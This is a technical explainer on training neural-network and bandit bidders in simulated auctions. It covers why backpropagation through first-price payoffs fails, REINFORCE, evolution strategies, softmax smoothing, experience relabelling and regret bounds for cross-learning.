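Training a bidder by backpropagating through the payoff of a first-price auction drives every bid to zero. In a simulator, the payoff is a formula, so software can compute its derivative with respect to the bid and then use the chain rule to find how to change each network weight. Backpropagation is the standard way to train neural networks, and its gradients are usually much less noisy than those of REINFORCE and PPO, which differentiate the log-probability of the bid but not the reward.

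### The payoff jumps

Suppose the learner in Auction A has a value of 0.5 and bids 0.25. If the rival bids 0.10, the learner wins, and a slightly higher bid would still win but cost more, so the derivative of the payoff is −1. If the rival bids 0.40, the learner loses, and a slightly higher bid would still lose, so the derivative is 0. In any single first-price auction, the derivative is likewise −1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so its average is minus the probability of winning. An update that follows this average can only lower the bid.

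Suppose the learner values the item at 0.5 and bids 0.25 against a rival who bids half its own value. The learner wins half the time, so the derivative of its payoff averages −0.5 across auctions. Following that derivative lowers the bid, even though 0.25 is already the best bid. The expected payoff from bidding *b* is (0.5 − *b*) × 2*b*, and its derivative, 1 − 4*b*, is zero at 0.25.

To find the missing 0.5, suppose the learner raises its bid from 0.25 to 0.26 in every auction:

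- In 50 per cent of auctions the rival bids below 0.25. The learner wins either way and pays 0.01 more, which costs 0.0050 on average.
- In 2 per cent the rival bids between 0.25 and 0.26. A loss becomes a win worth 0.24, which adds 0.0048 on average.
- In the other 48 per cent the learner loses either way.

The gain almost cancels the cost, and the match becomes exact as the raise shrinks to nothing. If *G*(*b*) is the probability that the highest rival bid is below *b*, and *g*(*b*) is the density of that bid at *b*, the derivative of the expected payoff is

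−*G*(*b*) + (*v* − *b*) × *g*(*b*).

In the example, the gradient of the expected reward is −0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 0. Backpropagation finds only the first term, −*G*(*b*), because in any finite sample of auctions a small enough raise in the bid doesn't change who wins. A larger sample makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

One can swap differentiation and averaging over the rivals' types only if the payoff in each single auction changes continuously with the bid. Kohring and colleagues derive this from the Leibniz integral rule, which allows kinks but not jumps. Where the payoff jumps, the derivative of the average also includes the size of the jump times the density of the random draws at that point. The rivals' random types make rewards noisy, but they also spread the rivals' bids over a range, so the expected payoff has no jump and a correct gradient exists.

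Following the wrong gradient quickly drives bids to zero. Suppose both bidders in Auction A bid a fraction *s* of their values. A bidder with value *v* wins with probability *v*, and raising *s* raises its bid at rate *v*, so the wrong gradient with respect to *s* is minus the average of *v*², or −1/3, whatever *s* is. With a step size of 0.01, *s* falls from its equilibrium value of 1/2 to zero in 150 updates. At *s* = 1/4 the true gradient is +2/3, so the updates lower *s* when raising it would increase the bidder's expected payoff.

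*Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues, 2021) describes this steady decline until all bidders bid zero at every value. That outcome is not an equilibrium here, since any bidder could then win every auction with a tiny bid. The paper also points out that the same problem rules out the deterministic policy gradient theorem, the usual formula for training a policy that does not randomise, because the formula contains the derivative of the payoff.

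In a second-price auction, the winner's bid does not affect the price, so the derivative of a bidder's reward with respect to its bid is zero whether it wins or loses. Backpropagation therefore leaves every bid unchanged.

### Random bids

REINFORCE avoids the problem because it needs only the payoff, not its derivative. If the learner draws its bid *b* from a bell curve with centre μ and standard deviation σ, the gradient of its expected payoff *u* with respect to the centre is

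the average of *u*(*b*) × (*b* − μ)/σ².

When a higher bid turns a narrow loss into a win, the reward appears in the sample and raises the centre.

This is the exact gradient for a bidder who randomises, but randomising lowers the expected payoff. In Auction A the loss is 2σ² and the best centre is still half the value, as long as the bids stay between 0 and 1/2. In other auctions randomising can also move the best centre. To approach the equilibrium, a learner therefore has to narrow its bell curve.

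Narrowing the curve makes the estimate noisier, because the formula divides by σ². With a value of 0.5 and a centre of 0.25, the estimate from one auction has a variance of 11 when σ is 0.05 and 311 when σ is 0.01. A critic that receives the learner's value roughly halves these variances, but they still grow as σ shrinks. If the centre is 0.24, the learner needs about 28,000 auctions when σ is 0.05, and about 810,000 when σ is 0.01, before the estimated gradient is two standard errors from zero and shows that the centre is too low. Kohring and colleagues also found in training that the variance of REINFORCE rose rapidly as the random bids approached the equilibrium, which is deterministic.

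A learner that draws its bids from a narrow bell curve can also get stuck. Suppose it values the item at 0.8 and its rival has no random type and always bids 0.40. If the curve's centre drifts to 0.30 while σ is 0.02, the learner wins about once in 3.5 million auctions, so nearly all rewards and updates are zero. *Zero Collapse* (2026) describes a failure of policy gradient methods when rewards are discontinuous. It comes with Derby, an open-source framework for simulating markets with daily auctions in which bidders carry forward what they have bought and spent.

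Some designers penalise losing bids so that a loss no longer earns exactly zero. *The Bidding Games* (2025) does this for a PPO bidder in auctions on the Polygon blockchain, where traders compete for profits that depend on the order of transactions. The bidder draws its bids from a Beta distribution, which, unlike a bell curve, never produces a bid outside the permitted range. A fixed penalty would not fix backpropagation, because its derivative is also zero. For methods that use only rewards, the penalty changes what the bidder learns to maximise. In Auction A, a penalty of 0.1 per loss raises the best bid for a value of 0.5 from 0.25 to 0.30, which lowers actual profit by 0.005 per auction.

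### Random network weights

*Evolution strategies* keep the bids deterministic and add the noise to the weights of the bidding network instead. Heidekrüger and colleagues built *neural pseudogradient ascent* on this idea, and Bichler and colleagues extended it to auctions with correlated values and risk-averse bidders. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of type profiles and compute each bidder's average payoff under the current networks. This is the baseline.
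2. For each bidder, make 64 copies of its network and add a small random vector ε to the weights of each copy.
3. Let each copy bid in the whole batch against the rivals' current networks, and subtract the baseline from its average payoff. Call the result φ.
4. Move the weights in the direction of the average of φ × ε/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

The method averages the payoffs over the rivals' types before it compares the copies, so the comparison includes auctions in which a higher bid turns a loss into a win. All copies also play the same batch of auctions, a use of common random numbers that makes the comparison less noisy.

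A network with a single weight *s*, which bids *s* times the value, shows how this works. Against an equilibrium rival in Auction A, its ex ante payoff is (2/3) × *s*(1 − *s*) when *s* is at most 1/2. The payoff is 0.1600 at *s* = 0.40, while a copy with *s* = 0.45 earns 0.1650 and one with *s* = 0.35 earns 0.1517. If σ is 0.05, the two copies give gradient estimates of 0.10 and 0.167, and their average, 0.133, is the true gradient. Without subtracting the baseline of 0.1600, the estimates would be 3.30 and −3.03. Their average is the same, but an estimate from only a few random copies could be far from the true gradient.

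The result is the gradient of the payoff averaged over networks near the current one, so it has a bias that shrinks as σ shrinks. It is also an ex ante gradient, which gives little weight to unlikely events, as Heidekrüger and colleagues note. In the ten-bidder auction, a bidder with a value of 0.5 wins once in 512 auctions, so its payoffs hardly affect the update and its bid may stay inaccurate for a long time.

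The method made it possible to study auctions that theory had not solved, including a one-round version of the sale with two local bidders and a global one, under a payment rule that governments have used in spectrum sales. The local bidders must together outbid the global one, but each is tempted to let the other pay. Bichler and colleagues found that the auction achieved about 84 per cent of the possible total value with risk-neutral bidders. With strongly risk-averse bidders it achieved about 98 per cent, and correlation between the local bidders' values made almost no difference. Small auctions took a few hundred updates, each lasting a few seconds at most.

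Zun Li and Michael Wellman published a similar approach in 2021. It uses evolution strategies both to find best responses and to reduce the bidders' regret, and it needs only noisy payoffs from a simulator, according to *Joint-perturbation simultaneous pseudo-gradient* (Martin and Sandholm, 2024).

The main computational burden is the number of auctions to simulate, because each bidder's network is altered in separate runs. With 20 bidders, each noise draw requires 20 runs of the batch. Martin and Sandholm alter all the networks at once, so one run is enough for all bidders, and multiply each bidder's payoff by that bidder's own noise. The rivals' changes are independent of the bidder's own, so they add noise to the estimate but do not bias it.

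They tested this on auctions with 10 and 20 bidders in which the auctioneer must solve an optimisation problem to choose the winners, and on a sequential first-price sale like Auction B with ten bidders and five items. Their method came about as close to equilibrium per update as the older method and took much less time. This speed advantage grows with the number of bidders and with the time it takes to run one auction.

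### Splitting the item

Kohring and colleagues change the auction instead of the learner. In their smoothed auction, the item is divisible and each bidder receives a share that depends on all the bids. Bidder *i* receives

exp(*b*ᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(*b*ⱼ/λ),

a formula known as the softmax. The temperature λ sets the amount of smoothing, and as it approaches zero the highest bidder gets the whole item. Each bidder also pays its share of the original price, which in a first-price auction is the highest bid.

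The learner again has a value of 0.5 and bids 0.25, with λ = 0.01. If the rival bids 0.26, the learner would lose the original auction, but here it receives 27 per cent of the item at a price of 0.26. The derivative of its payoff is +4.7, because a slightly higher bid would win a much larger share. If the rival bids 0.10, the derivative is −1, and if the rival bids 0.40, it is practically zero, as before. Close contests are rare, but backpropagation misses their large derivatives in the original auction. Averaged over the rival's bids, the derivative is now 0, as it should be.

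Martin and Sandholm (2024) point out in *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* that a softmax equals the average result of adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each input and picking the highest. A smoothed auction therefore allocates the item as if the auctioneer added a little noise to every bid before comparing them. REINFORCE and evolution strategies also add noise, the first to the bid and the second to the weights, but they have to estimate the average from samples. The softmax computes its average exactly, and the resulting payoff is smooth enough to differentiate.

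This makes the estimate less noisy. For a value of 0.5 and a bid of 0.25, the derivative from one smoothed auction has a variance of about 2.1 when λ is 0.01. The learner needs about 5,600 auctions to detect that a bid of 0.24 is too low, a fifth as many as REINFORCE needs at σ = 0.05. Reducing λ makes close contests rarer and their derivatives larger, so the variance rises in proportion to 1/λ. The variance of REINFORCE rises faster as σ shrinks, in proportion to 1/σ².

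The bias arises because the bidder trains in the smoothed auction instead of the original. Kohring and colleagues prove that expected payoffs in the two auctions differ by at most a constant times λ, so an equilibrium of the smoothed auction is an approximate equilibrium of the original. Against a rival who bids half its value, the bound for Auction A is about 3.4λ, or 0.034 at λ = 0.01. The actual error is usually much smaller. At equilibrium bids, it is about 0.0002 for a bidder with a value of 0.5 and about 0.007 for a bidder with a value of 1. The error is larger for the second bidder because it would win the original auction for certain but always gives up part of the item in the smoothed one.

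The proof assumes that bids rise strictly with values, that no stretch of the bidding function is nearly flat, and that values are not perfectly correlated. The paper suggests choosing λ so that the bias is about as large as the sampling error, since a smaller bias would make no visible difference.

Smoothing requires a simulator that can compute every bidder's share, so it needs the rivals' bids. A company that only learns whether it won a real auction cannot use smoothing, but it can use REINFORCE, which needs only the company's own bids and rewards.

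### How the three methods compared in 2023

Kohring and colleagues trained all three methods on one to eight items sold simultaneously in separate first-price auctions. A bidder's values for the items were independent, so the equilibrium was the same for every item. Each run had 2,000 updates, with 262,144 simulated auctions per update and λ = 0.01. The table gives averages over five runs. The distance is the root-mean-square difference between the learned bids and the equilibrium bids, and the loss is the largest estimated utility loss at any value.

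| Items | Distance: REINFORCE | Distance: evolution strategies | Distance: smoothed auction | Loss: REINFORCE | Loss: evolution strategies | Loss: smoothed auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.064 | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 8 | 0.187 | 0.104 | 0.036 | 0.331 | 0.127 | 0.034 |

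With one item, REINFORCE ended furthest from the equilibrium but had the smallest loss. This can happen because the payoff is nearly flat around the best bid. The one-item losses also differ little compared with their variation between runs, so they do not show that any method was better. With two or more items, distance from the equilibrium and loss rank the methods in the same order. When a learner judges each of eight bids by the total payoff, luck in the other seven sales adds noise to its estimate of each bid's value, which probably hurts REINFORCE most.

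With one item, an update took 0.009 seconds with REINFORCE or the smoothed auction and 0.155 seconds with evolution strategies, so a full run took about 18 seconds with either of the first two methods and a little over five minutes with evolution strategies. With eight items, an update took 0.012 seconds with either of the first two methods and 0.206 seconds with evolution strategies.

Larger batches soon stopped helping the smoothed auction. With the best temperature for each batch size, the distance fell from 0.0177 with 1,024 auctions per update to 0.0044 with 16,384, but only to 0.0042 with 4.2 million. The best temperature fell from 0.024 to 0.009, because larger batches average out more of the variation in the derivatives, which is greater at lower temperatures.

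The researchers' networks could also get stuck at zero for a different reason. Each network ends in a function that turns negative outputs into zero bids. If a network outputs a negative number for every value, it always bids zero, and small changes to its weights make no difference, so training cannot change it even with a correct payoff derivative. The researchers avoided such starting points by first training each network for 50 steps to bid its value.

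### What work since then adds

A newer approach is to calculate the missing term instead of blurring the auction. If all *n* bidders use the same increasing strategy β, and values have distribution *F* and density *f*, the density of the highest rival bid at β(*v*) is

(*n* − 1) × *F*(*v*)^(*n*−2) × *f*(*v*) / β′(*v*).

In the ten-bidder auction, where β(*v*) = 0.9*v*, a bidder with a value of 0.5 bids 0.45, where the density of the highest rival bid is 0.039. Multiplying this by the bidder's profit from winning, 0.05, gives 0.00195, which exactly offsets its probability of winning, 1/512. This calculation needs no sampling. In *Learning Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in Auction Games via Approximate Best Response*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) base their method on an analytic solution for the gradient. They prove that, close to the equilibrium of a symmetric auction, their method's convergence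 rate does not depend on the number of bidders, whereas the dependence was quadratic for earlier methods.

Learners that choose from a grid of bids avoid the jump. They adjust the probability of each bid, and their expected payoff is the sum of each bid's expected payoff weighted by its probability, so the gradient is the list of the bids' expected payoffs. In Auction A with a value of 0.5, the gradient's entries for bids of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 are 0.120, 0.125 and 0.120. Bürgermeister analyses these learners with exact expected payoffs and leaves the full analysis of noisy estimates to later work. Naboulsi finds that PPO and its variant PPG, which use sampled rewards on a grid, clearly beat two other deep-learning methods on takeover auctions, though Naboulsi tuned the learning rate only for PPO and PPG.

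Smoothing is also used in auction design. *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (Ho, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trains an auctioneer whose bidders respond strategically, so the training must account for how the bidders' equilibrium shifts when the rules change. A softmax turns scores for the bids, plus a score for not selling, into each bidder's chance of winning, and winners pay their own bids. Training this way reached higher revenue, and reached it sooner, than a method that uses only sampled revenues.

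The researchers used the hard maximum again when they measured the final revenue. With two bidders and one item, the learned auctions earned 0.404 out of a theoretical maximum of 0.417 when both bidders' values had the same distribution, and 0.435 out of 0.453 when one bidder was stronger. With two items, the theoretical maximum revenue is unknown. The learned auction earned 0.842, and another learned auction, in which bidding truthfully is optimal, earned 0.878.

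Even with a correct gradient, training may not settle down when all bidders learn at once. In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues (2025) prove that gradient-based learners in standard single-item auctions reach the equilibrium if they converge. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* (2026) guarantees convergence for certain symmetric learners, but not for bidders whose starting points, learning rates or estimation noise differ.

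## Can a bidder with one value learn from auctions it played with another?

A learner in Auction A may have a value of 0.9 in one auction and 0.3 in the next. If it learned about each value only from the auctions in which it held that value, it would waste most of its experience. It can instead learn about every value from each auction, because its value affects how much a win is worth to it but not whether a given bid wins.

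Thoma, Curry and colleagues treat each of the learner's types as a separate task, which is possible because the learner sees its own type. The possible bids and the auction's rules are the same in every task, and only the rewards differ. Researchers call learning many such tasks together multi-task reinforcement learning. The learner never sees its rivals' types, so they remain noise in its rewards.

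### One record, many values

Suppose the learner has a value of 0.9, bids 0.4 and wins, earning 0.5. The rival's bid does not depend on the learner's value, so the same bid would also have won with a value of 0.3, but it would have earned −0.1. A losing bid earns zero at any value. Experience relabelling replaces the value in a recorded auction with another one and recomputes the reward, so one real auction provides a training example for any value.

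Relabelling helps because the expected payoff of a bid *b* is (*v* − *b*) times its probability of winning, and that probability is the same for every value *v*. With 100 values and 10 bids, a learner without relabelling has to estimate 1,000 averages, while a learner with relabelling has to estimate only how often each of the 10 bids wins. A learner with a value of 0.5 can learn from about 6,000 auctions per bid that bidding 0.25 has a higher expected payoff than bidding 0.20. It can use the same auctions to learn that 0.20 is the better bid at a value of 0.4.

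In Auction B, the new value has to replace the old one in every round. Suppose a learner with a value of 0.9 loses round one with a bid of 0.1, sees a price of 0.6, and wins round two with a bid of 0.45. Relabelling the value as 0.5 leaves the loss and the price of 0.6 unchanged, but lowers the reward in round two from 0.45 to 0.05.

A bid may also be poor for the value that led to it but good for another. Against truthful rivals, every bidder should lose round one on purpose. Early in training, a learner with a high value is unlikely to try this, but one with a low value loses anyway. Relabelling lets the learner use those low-value records when training for high values. A neural network that receives the value as an input already transfers some knowledge between nearby values, such as 0.80 and 0.81, but relabelling also transfers it between distant ones, such as 0.1 and 0.9.

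### The algorithm step by step

Thoma, Curry and colleagues combine relabelling with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method whose critics estimate the expected reward of a particular bid in a particular state. Training repeats four steps:

1. **Play.** Draw a value for the learner and play an auction with bids from the current policy. Store each round's state, bid, reward and next state in a *replay buffer*, a memory of past rounds.
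2. **Relabel.** Take a random batch from the buffer, change the learner's value in it and recompute the rewards.
3. **Update the critics.** For each stored round, compute a target: the reward plus the estimated worth of the next state if the current policy bids there. Two critics make this estimate and the algorithm uses the lower one, which guards against overestimates. Then adjust both critics towards the target.
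4. **Update the policy.** Shift it towards bids that the critics rate highly, with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the bids are.

The fourth step differentiates the critic with respect to the bid. When software differentiates the payoff itself, bids are driven to zero. The critic avoids this problem because it learns the average payoff over many rival bids, and that average has no jump. In Auction A, an accurate critic returns (*v* − *b*) × 2*b*. At a value of 0.5 and a bid of 0.20, its derivative is 0.2, which is the true gradient.

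SAC also normally uses entropy to keep a policy random, which would lower a bidder's payoff. Thoma, Curry and colleagues set a target entropy of −10 for Auction A. A bell curve with that entropy has a standard deviation of roughly 0.00001, so the policy can become almost deterministic.

Relabelling needs an off-policy method, which can learn from bids that its current policy would not make. REINFORCE and PPO are on-policy. Suppose a policy bids half its value on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the learner takes a winning bid of 0.4 made with a value of 0.9 and relabels the value as 0.3. At a value of 0.3, the policy's mean bid is 0.15, which is already the best bid, so the true gradient is zero. But the relabelled payoff is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the REINFORCE update is −0.1 × (0.40 − 0.15)/0.05² = −10, a large update that moves the mean bid below the best one.

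The learner could correct for this by weighting the record by the bid's probability at the new value divided by its probability at the original value. That weight is about 0.000006, so the record would count for almost nothing. A critic avoids this problem because it only has to learn that a bid of 0.4 at a value of 0.3 earns −0.08 on average, which is true however the bid was chosen.

### Choosing the new values

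Thoma, Curry and colleagues do not specify in their pseudocode how to choose the new values, and they leave richer strategies to later work. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) had already introduced a version of relabelling for agents that try to reach a goal. Its simplest form stores a failed attempt a second time, as though the agent had been aiming for the state where it ended up. This works because the goal affects the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them.

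*Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward function that best explains observed behaviour, to choose the new task. In Auction A, a bid of 0.4 best fits a value of 0.8, because 0.4 is the equilibrium bid for that value.

Another option is to use every task at once, but computation then grows with the number of tasks. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, avoid most of the extra computation with a network that outputs estimates for all goals in a single pass. In a survival game with 512 goals, training on all of them this way was 34 per cent slower than training on one goal at a time. Copying every record 512 times, once for each goal, was 264 times slower than the new method.

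The network did worse on some easy goals because it had to divide its capacity among all the goals. Training it alongside an ordinary network that receives the goal as an input fixed this. The method requires a finite list of goals, so a bidder would have to restrict its values to a grid.

### Six small experiments

Thoma, Curry and colleagues tested their algorithm on six small auctions with known best responses. Four were sales like Auctions A and B. The other two were versions of the procurement auction in which a buyer splits a contract into halves. In round one of these, suppliers can offer to do the whole contract as well as half of it, so to lose that round the learner has to price both offers too high.

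The table gives the best possible average payoff and the learned policy's average payoff over 4,000 simulated auctions. The last column gives the standard error of a 4,000-auction average for a bidder who plays the best response, calculated from the exact distribution of payoffs.

| Auction | Bidders | Rounds | Rivals | Best possible | Achieved | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price sale | 2 | 1 | equilibrium | 0.1667 | 0.1654 | 0.0037 |
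| First-price sale (Auction A) | 2 | 1 | equilibrium | 0.1667 | 0.1657 | 0.0029 |
| First-price sale (Auction B) | 3 | 2 | truthful | 0.1458 | 0.1442 | 0.0031 |
| First-price sale (Auction B) | 3 | 2 | equilibrium | 0.25 | 0.262 | 0.0036 |
| Procurement | 2 | 2 | truthful | 0.9 | 0.8813 | 0.0038 |
| Procurement | 3 | 2 | equilibrium | 0.05 | 0.0498 | 0.0007 |

In four of the six auctions, the gap is smaller than the standard error, so we can tell from the payoffs that the policies are good, but not how good they are. The learned bids are more informative in Auction A, where their reported distance from the best bids is 0.0087. If this is a root-mean-square distance, the true loss is about 0.00015, well below the reported gap of 0.0010.

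Auction B with truthful rivals is the main test of memory. The learner's payoff is only about one standard error above 0.141, the payoff of the best policy without memory, so it does not show whether the learner uses the price. A plot of the learned bids in round two is better evidence, because they closely follow the best response. In round one, the learned bids are about 0.05, and the optimum is zero. This error hardly matters, because a bid of 0.05 beats two truthful rivals only once in 400 auctions.

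The payoff of 0.262 printed for Auction B with equilibrium rivals cannot be right. No policy can earn more than 0.25 on average there, and 0.262 is more than three standard errors above that. The paper attributes the excess to sampling, but it also reports a difference of only 0.002, which would fit a payoff of 0.252.

The shortfall in the procurement auction with a truthful rival, 0.0187, is about five standard errors, so it is real. The learner loses round one, as it should, and works out the rival's cost, but in round two it asks for about 0.018 less than the best request, which is almost exactly the lost payoff. In Auction A the payoff is flat around the best bid, but here each 0.01 below the best request lowers the payoff by 0.01, and asking for slightly more than the rival earns nothing.

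Thoma, Curry and colleagues report no run without relabelling, so their experiments do not show how much it contributed. SAC alone might have done as well in auctions this small. The researchers also adjusted the settings between auctions, for example using smaller networks and higher learning rates for Auction B with equilibrium rivals. The rivals' strategies were fixed in every run, so the buffer never held records of rivals who had since changed their behaviour.

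### When a record can change its value

Relabelling gives the correct average if three conditions hold. The learner's value must be independent of its rivals' values, the learner must know how to recompute its payoff for a different value, and the recorded state must include everything the learner has seen and done. Rivals may respond to the learner's bids, which are in the record, but they must not respond to its value directly.

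The last condition matters in auctions that reveal little. Suppose the auctioneer in Auction B does not announce the price. A learner that lost round one to truthful rivals with a bid of 0.6 knows that at least one rival had a value above 0.6, while a learner that bid 0.1 and lost knows only that at least one had a value above 0.1. If the record of round two leaves out the round-one bid, relabelling mixes these two situations in the wrong proportions.

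The condition on values fails when types are correlated. Suppose the learner bids *b* at a value of *v*, and relabels the record to *v*′. The relabelled rewards then average

(*v*′ − *b*) × P(win | *b*, *v*),

but the correct average is

(*v*′ − *b*) × P(win | *b*, *v*′).

More data cannot remove the difference between the two. It disappears only if the chance of winning with a given bid does not depend on the learner's value.

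*An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria* (Heymann and Mertikopoulos, 2026) uses a simple auction with correlated values. A hidden coin toss decides whether both bidders draw their values from between 0 and 2/3 or between 1/3 and 1. Suppose the rival bids half its value. A learner with a value of 0.8 knows that the coin landed on the high side, so the rival's bid is uniform between 1/6 and 1/2. The learner's best bid is 0.483, which earns 0.301 on average.

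Suppose the learner has tried every bid equally often at every value and relabels all the records to 0.8. Half of the records come from the low side, where the rival bids less, so the learner bids too low. In the relabelled data, the best bid appears to be 1/3, with an expected payoff of 0.35. That bid actually earns 0.233, which is 22 per cent less than the best bid earns. A learner with a value of 0.3 bids too high, at 0.192 instead of 0.15, and earns 8 per cent less than it could.

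Heymann and Mertikopoulos avoid the bias by giving up reuse. They treat each combination of a bidder and a value as a separate agent, and calculate its payoff only over situations where that value occurs. On the coin-toss auction, their method found strategies where no agent could gain more than 0.000012 by changing its own strategy. The method needs the joint distribution of values, which a learner that only plays the auction does not have.

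Correlation is also unavoidable in Naboulsi's due-diligence contests, where a high estimate of the company's worth makes high rival estimates more likely.

The learner may also not know how to recompute its payoff. An advertiser that shows the same banner to someone several times usually gains less each time. To relabel a record, the advertiser would need to know how past wins change the value of the next one. *DynamAuction* (Patard, Pla and colleagues, 2026) simulates auctions in which the value of a win depends on earlier wins and part of the reward can arrive after a delay. On the benchmark task, SAC, PPO and a third deep-learning method earned less than algorithms that use a model of these effects to plan several auctions ahead.

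### How much reuse is worth

Thoma, Curry and colleagues did not measure the gain from relabelling, but theorists have calculated it for one-round auctions. They treat bidding as a *contextual bandit*, where a learner repeatedly sees a context, chooses an action and receives a reward. Here the context is the learner's value and the action is its bid. The usual measure of performance is regret, which is how much less the learner earns in total than it would with the best fixed rule for turning values into bids.

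Suppose there are *C* possible values, *K* possible bids and *T* auctions. A learner that treats each value separately has about *T*/*C* auctions for each, and its regret for one value grows like √(*KT*/*C*). Its total regret over all *C* values therefore grows like √(*CKT*). *Contextual Bandits With Cross-Learning* (Balseiro, Golrezaei and colleagues, 2018) shows that a learner can reduce this to √(*KT*) by using each auction's outcome to learn about all values. With 100 values, the bound is about ten times smaller. These bounds, like the others below, ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

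One of their algorithms, UCB1.CL, keeps an average payoff for each bid and value, and updates the averages for all values after every auction. It then chooses the bid with the highest average plus a bonus that shrinks as it tries that bid more often. Because the payoff is linear in the value, the algorithm needs to store only each bid's win rate and average payment.

Values and bids are continuous, so a learner has to round them. Finer rounding reduces the error but leaves more to learn. Balancing the two gives a regret of *T*^(3/4) if the learner doesn't reuse results across values and *T*^(2/3) if it does. Balseiro and colleagues show that no algorithm can do better than *T*^(2/3) if it learns only whether it won and what it paid, even if its value never changes. With reuse, learning to bid for every value is therefore about as hard as learning to bid for one.

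The benefit disappears, and regret returns to √(*CKT*), if an adversary can choose both the learner's values and the outcomes. The adversary can then present the values one at a time and arrange the outcomes so that nothing the learner sees at one value helps with the next. Learning is therefore easier when the learner's own type is drawn at random.

If outcomes can change arbitrarily over time but the bidder's values are random, the bidder has to divide each observed payoff by the probability of having made that bid, averaged over its possible values. Balseiro and colleagues had to assume that the distribution of values was known to do this without a worse bound. Estimating the distribution from past values is hard because the current policy already depends on those values, and a small error in a small probability greatly changes the result of the division. Schneider and Zimmert (2024),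 in *Optimal cross-learning for contextual bandits with unknown context distributions*, freeze a copy of the policy for a block of auctions and estimate the probabilities from fresh values, which restores the √(*KT*) bound. *High Probability Bound for Cross-Learning Contextual Bandits with Unknown Context Distributions* (2024) extends the guarantee, which had covered only the average over many runs, to one that holds with high probability.

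A learner can also reuse outcomes across bids. If a bid of 0.4 wins, any higher bid would have won too. If it loses and the auctioneer announces the winning bid, the learner knows which higher bids would have won. Huang and Huang (2025), in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Cross-Learning Contextual Bandits with Graphical Feedback*, combine both kinds of reuse and prove a regret bound of √(*αT*), where α is the size of the largest set of bids in which no bid reveals the outcome of another. In a first-price auction with announced winning bids, every bid reveals the outcome of all higher ones, so α is 1. The table applies the three bounds to a million auctions with values and bids between 0 and 1.

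| Reuse | What the learner sees | Regret | Regret after a million auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | whether it won | *T*^(3/4) | 31,600 |
| Across values | whether it won | *T*^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Across values and bids | also the winning bid | *T*^(1/2) | 1,000 |

Huang and Huang also ran the comparison missing from the work of Thoma, Curry and colleagues. Their simulation had 1,000 contexts, 9 actions and 10,000 rounds, with α = 4. Regret was 2,583 without reuse, 2,404 with reuse across actions only, 733 with reuse across contexts only and 476 with both. Each context came up only about ten times, so a separate learner for each had barely one round per action. The losses were synthetic rather than taken from an auction. All of these results concern single-round decisions, so they do not show how much relabelling helps in Auction B.

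### Reuse when values are correlated

Balseiro and colleagues note that reuse is impossible if the correlation between values and rival bids can take any form. When the correlation has a known structure, a learner can share outcomes only between values that face the same distribution of rival bids. If the values form κ such groups, the regret bound is √(κKT). The coin-toss auction has three groups, which are the values below 1/3, those above 2/3 and those in between. A value in the middle group is equally likely under either side of the coin, so every value in that group faces the same distribution. Sharing within the groups removes the bias, and the bound is only about 1.7 times as large as with full reuse.

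Sharing can also help when the assumption of independence is wrong. Balseiro and colleagues took 10 million auctions from an advertising exchange, removed one bidder whose values they knew, and let their algorithms bid in its place. The bidder's values had a correlation of about 0.4 with the highest rival bid, but the algorithms that shared outcomes across all values still had much lower regret over 100,000 auctions than those that did not.

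Balseiro and colleagues leave the explanation open, but the separate learners probably had too little data. With 100 possible bids and ten ranges of values, 100,000 auctions provide an average of 100 for each combination of bid and range. A biased estimate from ten times as much data can be more accurate. With enough auctions, however, the separate learners should do better, because their errors keep shrinking while the bias remains.

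A learner can also estimate how competition depends on its situation instead of assuming the two are independent. *Online Bidding for Contextual First-Price Auctions with Budgets under One-Sided Information Feedback* (2026) takes this approach for bidders with a limited budget.

### Budgets as types

A budget can play the same role as a value, because it affects what a bidder wants but not how the market responds to a given bid. *HALO* (Dong, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies this to online advertising, where one platform bids for many advertisers with very different budgets. The platform bids the estimated value of each advertising slot multiplied by a coefficient.

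Dong and colleagues study second-price auctions in which a constant coefficient that exactly uses up the budget is almost optimal. Suppose a trial run for an advertiser with a budget of 100 spends 140. The run fails for that budget, but its coefficient is almost optimal for a budget of 140. Dong and colleagues therefore store each run under the amount it spent and train a model to predict the coefficient from the budget.

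On a public benchmark with 48 advertisers and the original budgets, the method won an average of 43.8 conversions, such as sales, per advertiser, while the best of eight other methods won 34.2. It spent 99 per cent of the budget, and the others spent between 45 and 82 per cent. Dong and colleagues also replaced the usual neural-network output with smooth curves that relate budgets to coefficients, so the improvement does not come from relabelling alone.

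## Does training reach an equilibrium when every bidder learns, and how can anyone check?

In self-play all bidders learn at once, so a learner's results vary both because its rivals' values are random and because their policies keep changing. The learner cannot tell from its rewards which of the two caused a change in its results.

Suppose the learner in Auction A has a value of 0.8 and bids 0.4 against a rival who bids half its value. It wins 16 auctions out of 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If the rival learns to bid 55 per cent of its value, the learner's average falls to 14.5 out of 20. A learner that has won 14 out of 20 cannot tell whether its rival has changed its bidding or has drawn high values. It would need about 270 auctions before the change and 270 after it for the difference to reach two standard errors, and by then the rival may have changed again.

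A simulator can separate the effect of random types from the effect of changing policies. Pieroth and colleagues play a batch of auctions with everyone's current policies before updating them and playing a new batch. Only the types vary within a batch, so a larger batch averages out their randomness without including outdated policies. A company bidding in a real market cannot hold its rivals' policies fixed, and if it averages over a longer period, it includes more auctions against policies its rivals no longer use.

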